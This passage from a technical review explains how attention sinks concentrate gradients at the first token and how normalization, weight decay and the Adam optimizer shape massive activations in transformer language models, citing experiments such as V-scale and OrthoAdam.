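Researchers could separate these possibilities in a trained model by setting each residual sink to its average value at every token. If the loss hardly changed, the model would not depend on differences in the sink's size between tokens. If the loss rose, they could restore the normalization layers' original divisors while keeping the averaged values. If the loss then returned to its original level, that would show that the increase came from the change in rescaling.

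## How gradients and weight decay set the size of massive activations

Normalization removes a vector's length before each block reads it, so it is puzzling that training pushes a few activations into the thousands. An attention sink doesn't need values that large. In a vector with 4,096 coordinates of about size 1, two values of 100 and 200 already account for 92% of the squared length, and further growth changes the next block's input less and less. The forward pass can therefore explain why the first token's vector has a fixed direction, but it mostly doesn't determine the vector's size.

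A vector's length matters in the backward pass because a normalization layer divides the gradients passing back through it by the vector's rms. Yihong Chen and colleagues use this to explain massive activations in *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks*, first posted in March 2026 and later revised. They argue that attention sinks cause gradients to pile up at the first token, and that massive activations damp those gradients.

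### Why gradients pile up at a sink

Gradients travel backward along the same attention weights that carry information forward. Suppose token t gives a weight of aₜₛ to token s, and gₜ is the gradient at the head's output for token t. The gradient at the value vector of s is then

a weighted sum, Σ aₜₛ gₜ, over s itself and every later token t

For example, suppose 1,000 later tokens each give a sink a weight of 0.5, and each has a gradient of length 1. Those gradients add up to a length of 500 at the sink if they all point the same way, and about 16 if they are perpendicular to each other. A token that gets a weight of 0.01 from the same 1,000 tokens receives a gradient of length 10 or about 0.3 in the same two cases, so the sink's gradient is 50 times larger in both.

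Chen and colleagues proved a more general version for fixed attention weights. They treat each gₜ as a shared average μ plus random noise. The expected squared length of the sink's gradient is then at least M²‖μ‖², where M is the total attention the sink receives.

In Llama-style models with 0.1, 0.3 and 1 billion parameters, trained on 10 to 26 billion tokens, the first token's gradient at the normalized input to attention was typically 10 to 100 times the average for other early tokens. Such a token is called a gradient sink. Gradients spiked at the first token's key and, several times more strongly, at its value. The first token's query gets no gradient, because that token can attend only to itself whatever its query is. Several pretrained language models showed the same pattern.

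### How a long vector damps the gradient

Let G be the length of the gradient that arrives at the output of an RMSNorm layer, and g_max the largest gain. The Jacobian of RMSNorm implies that

gradient passed back ≤ (g_max / rms(x)) · G

The gradient passed back stays below τ if rms(x) is at least g_max · G/τ. If a token's gradient is 40 times the usual size, an rms 40 times the usual size offsets it. In a vector of 4,096 coordinates, massive activations of 1,000 and 2,000 raise the rms from 1 to about 35 when the other coordinates have size 1, which would cancel most of a 40-fold increase in the gradient.

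In the trained models, the attention blocks amplified gradients most at the first token, and normalization then shrank them almost exactly in inverse proportion to the vector's length. Except in the first layer, the gradient in the residual stream was about the same size before and after each attention block. The first token stood out less in the feed-forward blocks, which fits the claim that the excess gradient comes from attention.

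These measurements show that long vectors damp gradients, as the formula implies, but not that training lengthens the vectors for that reason. The loss contains no penalty for large gradients. Training could still lengthen the first token's vector through a feedback loop, in which large gradients cause large updates to the weights that write the vector, and it lengthens until the gradients weaken. The damping also reduces gradients only for earlier computation, not for the value matrix in the same block, whose gradient depends on the normalized vector.

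### Testing the account with V-scale

If gradient pressure drives the growth, weakening the gradients by other means should make massive activations smaller and leave sinks in place. Chen and colleagues tested this with a change they call V-scale, which replaces each value vector v with

v̂ = v · ‖v‖² / (‖v‖² + C)

where C is a learned number for each head. Attention weights depend on queries and keys, so V-scale does not alter them directly. If the squared length of v is a tenth of C, V-scale shrinks the vector to 9% of its length and reduces gradients perpendicular to it by the same factor. If it is ten times C, both keep 91% of their size. Sink tokens usually have short value vectors, so V-scale mainly affects them.

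In the 0.3-billion-parameter model, V-scale lowered the median ratio of the first token's gradient to that of other early tokens from about 40.3 to 5.6. The sinks remained and became slightly stronger in several layers. The first token's vector and the feed-forward outputs that lengthen it became clearly shorter. The 1-billion-parameter model changed in the same way.

V-scale also shrinks the values, so its effect could come from the forward pass. To rule this out, Chen and colleagues trained a 0.3-billion-parameter control that used the original values in the forward pass and applied V-scale's derivative only to the gradients. Massive activations shrank by a similar amount, and substantial sinks remained.

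This control is the best evidence for the gradient account. It has the same forward computation as an ordinary pre-norm transformer, so the design does not force a model with sinks to have such large activations. But the experiment covers one small model, and altered gradients may change training in other ways. The smaller massive activations may also still affect the sink's key, since even a tenfold reduction can leave them dominating the vector's direction.

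V-scale had little effect on ordinary performance. At 1 billion parameters, perplexity on WikiText was 22.83 (22.84 for the baseline), and average accuracy on ten tasks was 52.2% (51.6% for the baseline). It helped much more when Chen and colleagues stored weights and activations as 8-bit integers, with one fixed scale for all tokens. On a test of finding one fact among several similar ones, accuracy fell from 65.0% to 2.8% in the baseline but only from 71.6% to 56.0% with V-scale. A fixed scale has to cover the largest activations, which leaves few distinct values for the rest.

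Gates on the attention output also weaken the returning gradients, because they multiply both the forward signal and the gradient. Kim, Shin and Park (2026), in *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes*, trained models of the Pythia-410M design both with and without such gates. The gates cut the first token's gradient ratio from 25.4 to 5.67 and the measure of its largest activations from 320 to 67.4. They also cut the average attention to the first token from 0.084 to 0.013, so we can't tell from this result how much of the drop in activations came from weaker gradients and how much from weaker sinks.

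### A floor, not a level

The bound gives a minimum rms that would keep gradients small. Every larger rms also satisfies it, so it doesn't predict where growth stops or whether the activation later shrinks. McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos (2026) studied those questions in *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation*. They trained a model with 51 million parameters, saving it every 500 steps, and analysed public checkpoints of Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

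The bound concerns the rms of the whole vector, and the experiments suggest that no single coordinate has a special role in damping. In the 51-million-parameter model, the product of the first token's gradient and its rms was 0.94 when the massive activation was removed, and between 0.89 and 0.95 when another large coordinate was removed instead. But removing the massive activation changed the rms by only about 5%, so this test covers a narrow range of rms values.

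In a second experiment, McClendon and colleagues doubled the massive activation in one copy of the model. In another copy, they enlarged the 16 largest coordinates together by enough to produce the same rms. After 300 more training steps, 73% of the excess rms had disappeared in the first copy and 71% in the second, although the first change had distorted the vector's direction 11 times as much. Training seems to regulate the total size of the vector, at least in this model.

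The distinction matters less late in training. In Pythia-410M, the three largest coordinates made up 55% of the first token's squared length at step 16,000 and 99% at step 143,000, by which point the total rms depended almost entirely on them.

### Weight decay and the peak

Massive activations in the 51-million-parameter model grew, peaked and then declined. McClendon and colleagues explain the peak as a balance between the growth that the optimizer produces and weight decay, whose pull is proportional to the size of the weights. If m is the size of the massive activation, λ is the strength of the decay and c is a constant, a simple version of their model is

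rate of growth = c/m − λm

with both terms multiplied by the learning rate. Growth slows as m increases, and it stops when c/m equals λm, which gives

m = √(c/λ)

The peak size is therefore proportional to λ^(−1/2), so quadrupling the decay halves it. With no decay, m keeps growing as the square root of time.

McClendon and colleagues trained with λ at 0.05, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4. The peak's size scaled as λ to a power between −0.51 and −0.57, depending on how they estimated the peak, and stronger decay made the peak come earlier. With no decay, they saw no peak within the training run. They chose the c/m term to fit the measured power, so the match does not test that term independently. The norm of the weights that write the activation did grow as the square root of time before the peak, which is a better check.

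The evidence about the decline is more limited. Starting from a checkpoint near the peak, McClendon and colleagues continued training with and without weight decay. The median activation kept rising without weight decay. With weight decay, it fell by 11% at a constant learning rate and by 18% when the learning rate also fell. This shows that weight decay causes the decline in typical activations. However, with weight decay and a constant learning rate, the massive activation levelled off rather than falling.

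Weight decay also does not cause the massive activation's decline by shrinking the weights that write it. At λ = 0.1, the norm of those weights rose from 10.8 to 11.5 during the decline, but the activation per unit of weight norm fell from 4.2 to 3.2, so the activation fell by about 19%. McClendon and colleagues do not know why it fell while the weights grew.

Larger models also develop bigger massive activations without weight decay. The table gives some optimizer settings that Sun, Canziani and colleagues tried in their 7-billion-parameter design. The standard run used a weight decay of 0.1, a learning rate of 0.0003 and a β₂ of 0.95, where β₂ sets how slowly the Adam optimizer updates its running average of squared gradients.

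| Change to the standard run | Perplexity | Sink ratio (%) | Peak activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.1 | 46.0 | 3,818 |
| No weight decay | 10.4 | 33.8 | 12,275 |
| Learning rate 0.000075 | 11.8 | 18.6 | 1,447 |
| Learning rate 0.0012 | 10.2 | 39.2 | 2,723 |
| β₂ = 0.9 | 10.1 | 49.0 | 2,832 |
| β₂ = 0.999 | 10.7 | 20.9 | 1,855 |

Removing weight decay more than tripled the peak activation, while fewer heads had sinks and perplexity got slightly worse. Sun, Canziani and colleagues conclude that once massive activations dominate the normalized vector, making them larger does little to strengthen a sink. The run without decay fits both this view and the balance model, in which only decay stops the growth. But it is a single run, and changing other settings also changed the peak by a factor of two or more.

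### Why the size sits in a few coordinates

Damping depends on the rms, so it doesn't explain why so much of the first token's length sits in a few coordinates. A vector whose only large values are 1,000 and 2,000 has a norm of about 2,236. If the model spread that length evenly over 4,096 coordinates, each would be about 35 and none would stand out, but the rms and the damping would be the same.

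The optimizer is the main suspected cause. Adam, which most language-model developers have used in some form, keeps a running average of each weight's squared gradient and divides the weight's update by the square root of that average. The update therefore depends on the choice of axes. For a gradient of (3, 4), Adam's first step moves both weights by the same amount. If we rotate the axes so that the same gradient becomes (5, 0), Adam moves only along the first axis, which is a different direction. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) follows the gradient, so it takes the same step either way. The LessWrong post *Adam Optimizer Causes Privileged Basis in Transformer* explains that rotating a network's parameters, training it with SGD and undoing the rotation gives the same network as training without the rotation, but doing this with Adam gives a different one.

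In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) provisionally blamed this property of Adam for outliers in single coordinates, and confidently ruled out LayerNorm and rounding errors as causes. In *From Attention to Activation*, Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2024) then tested the idea with OrthoAdam, an optimizer that rotates the gradients before computing Adam's averages. OrthoAdam nearly eliminated outlier activations.

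In a smaller experiment, *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Neural Network Training* (He, Noci and colleagues, 2024) compared Adam with SGD on a simple image classifier. Normalization layers increased outliers with both optimizers, but Adam always produced more of them. SGD learned just as fast in this task, so slower learning doesn't explain why it produced fewer. *S2D* (2026) reviews this line of work and concludes that extreme activations are mostly a product of the optimizer and not something the model needs.

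The rotation experiments don't fully support that conclusion. They show that a model doesn't need its outliers to line up with single coordinates. The first token's vector could still be very long in a rotated model, and tests that measure only how unevenly the length is spread across coordinates would miss it. Researchers could check by measuring the first token's norm in a model trained with OrthoAdam.

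Adam also helps keep the large coordinates large. In Pythia-410M, McClendon and colleagues compared weight decay with how strongly the loss gradient pushes the weights behind each coordinate to grow. The raw push was about 0.0001, far below the decay strength of 0.01. After they applied Adam's division, the push on large coordinates exceeded the decay, because Adam magnifies small but persistent gradients.

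#### Different seeds, different coordinates

Which coordinates hold massive activations depends on the random seed used in training. McClendon and colleagues found the following three largest coordinates at the sink token.

| Model | Seed | Largest coordinates |
|---|---|---|
| 51 million parameters | 1337 | 207, 399, 308 |
| 51 million parameters | 2024 | 263, 114, 399 |
| Pythia-410M | Default | 357, 130, 966 |
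| Pythia-410M | 1 | 110, 345, 27 |
| Pythia-410M | 2 | 424, 584, 216 |

In the default Pythia-410M run, the three coordinates that ended up with massive activations were the three largest from about step 4,000 of 143,000 onward. Coordinates that later collapsed had received a similar push from the optimizer, so it is still unclear why these three survived.

The coordinates can also partly compensate for one another. At step 16,000, removing any one of the three lowered average attention to the first token by only 0.004 to 0.015, while removing all three lowered it by 0.08. Deleting a single massive activation may therefore understate how much a model relies on the group.

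### Larger peaks where sinks were rare

The gradient account has the most trouble explaining the training runs that left early positions out of the loss. Sinks were rare in those runs, but peak activations were higher than in the standard run, in most cases about ten times as high. If sinks create the pressure and massive activations relieve it, we would expect fewer sinks to go with smaller activations.

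The bound sets only a minimum size, so it is consistent with these results but can't predict them or explain the tenfold increase. Weight decay can't explain the increase either, since Sun, Canziani and colleagues did not vary it in those runs.

The conflict could come from the 64-token test, which could miss sinks at the later positions that those models were trained on. If such sinks exist, thousands of tokens could still send gradients back to the first token. Researchers could check by measuring both gradients and attention at those positions. If both were spread evenly, the large peaks would need another cause.

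*Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks* comes closest to a reply, with a general remark that separating sinks from massive activations by changing the design does not explain why standard training produces them together. That is a fair point about changes to normalization, but it doesn't address the late-position runs, which kept the standard design and changed only the loss. The life-cycle study doesn't discuss those runs either.

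In *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust*, Vemula (2026) split the residual stream into one part for intermediate work and a protected part for the final prediction. In models with 160 and 290 million parameters, massive activations formed again at the first token in the protected part. Vemula takes this as a sign that they serve a function. But if attention blocks never read the protected part, large values there could neither supply a sink's key nor damp gradients from attention, so their function would have to be something else.

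### Whether the two explanations compete

The forward and backward explanations can both be right, even though they seem to reverse cause and effect. Shi and colleagues describe sinks as a downstream consequence of massive activations, based on the order of layers in a trained model. Chen and colleagues are describing changes over thousands of training steps, in which massive activations develop as a response to sinks. For example, a weak sink early in training could concentrate gradients on the first token and lengthen its vector, which would make its key more constant and strengthen the sink.

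Many of the earlier experiments fit both explanations. Giving each head a learned key removes the need for a constant vector at the first token, but it also sends the returning gradients to the learned key instead of to that token. Gates also change both the forward and backward passes. The backward-only control separates the two explanations and supports a role for gradients in setting the size of massive activations. Models such as Llama 2 7B collapse when these activations are deleted, which shows that trained blocks also depend on them in the forward pass.

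The explanations differ on which effect starts the process. Kim, Shin and Park found that sinks, concentrated gradients and a long first-token vector emerged together during training, so their results don't show which came first. More frequent checkpoints from the first few thousand steps would help, as would a larger backward-only control with several seeds. If that control had sinks as strong as usual but first-token vectors no longer than those of ordinary tokens, it would be strong evidence against forward explanations that require massive activations.
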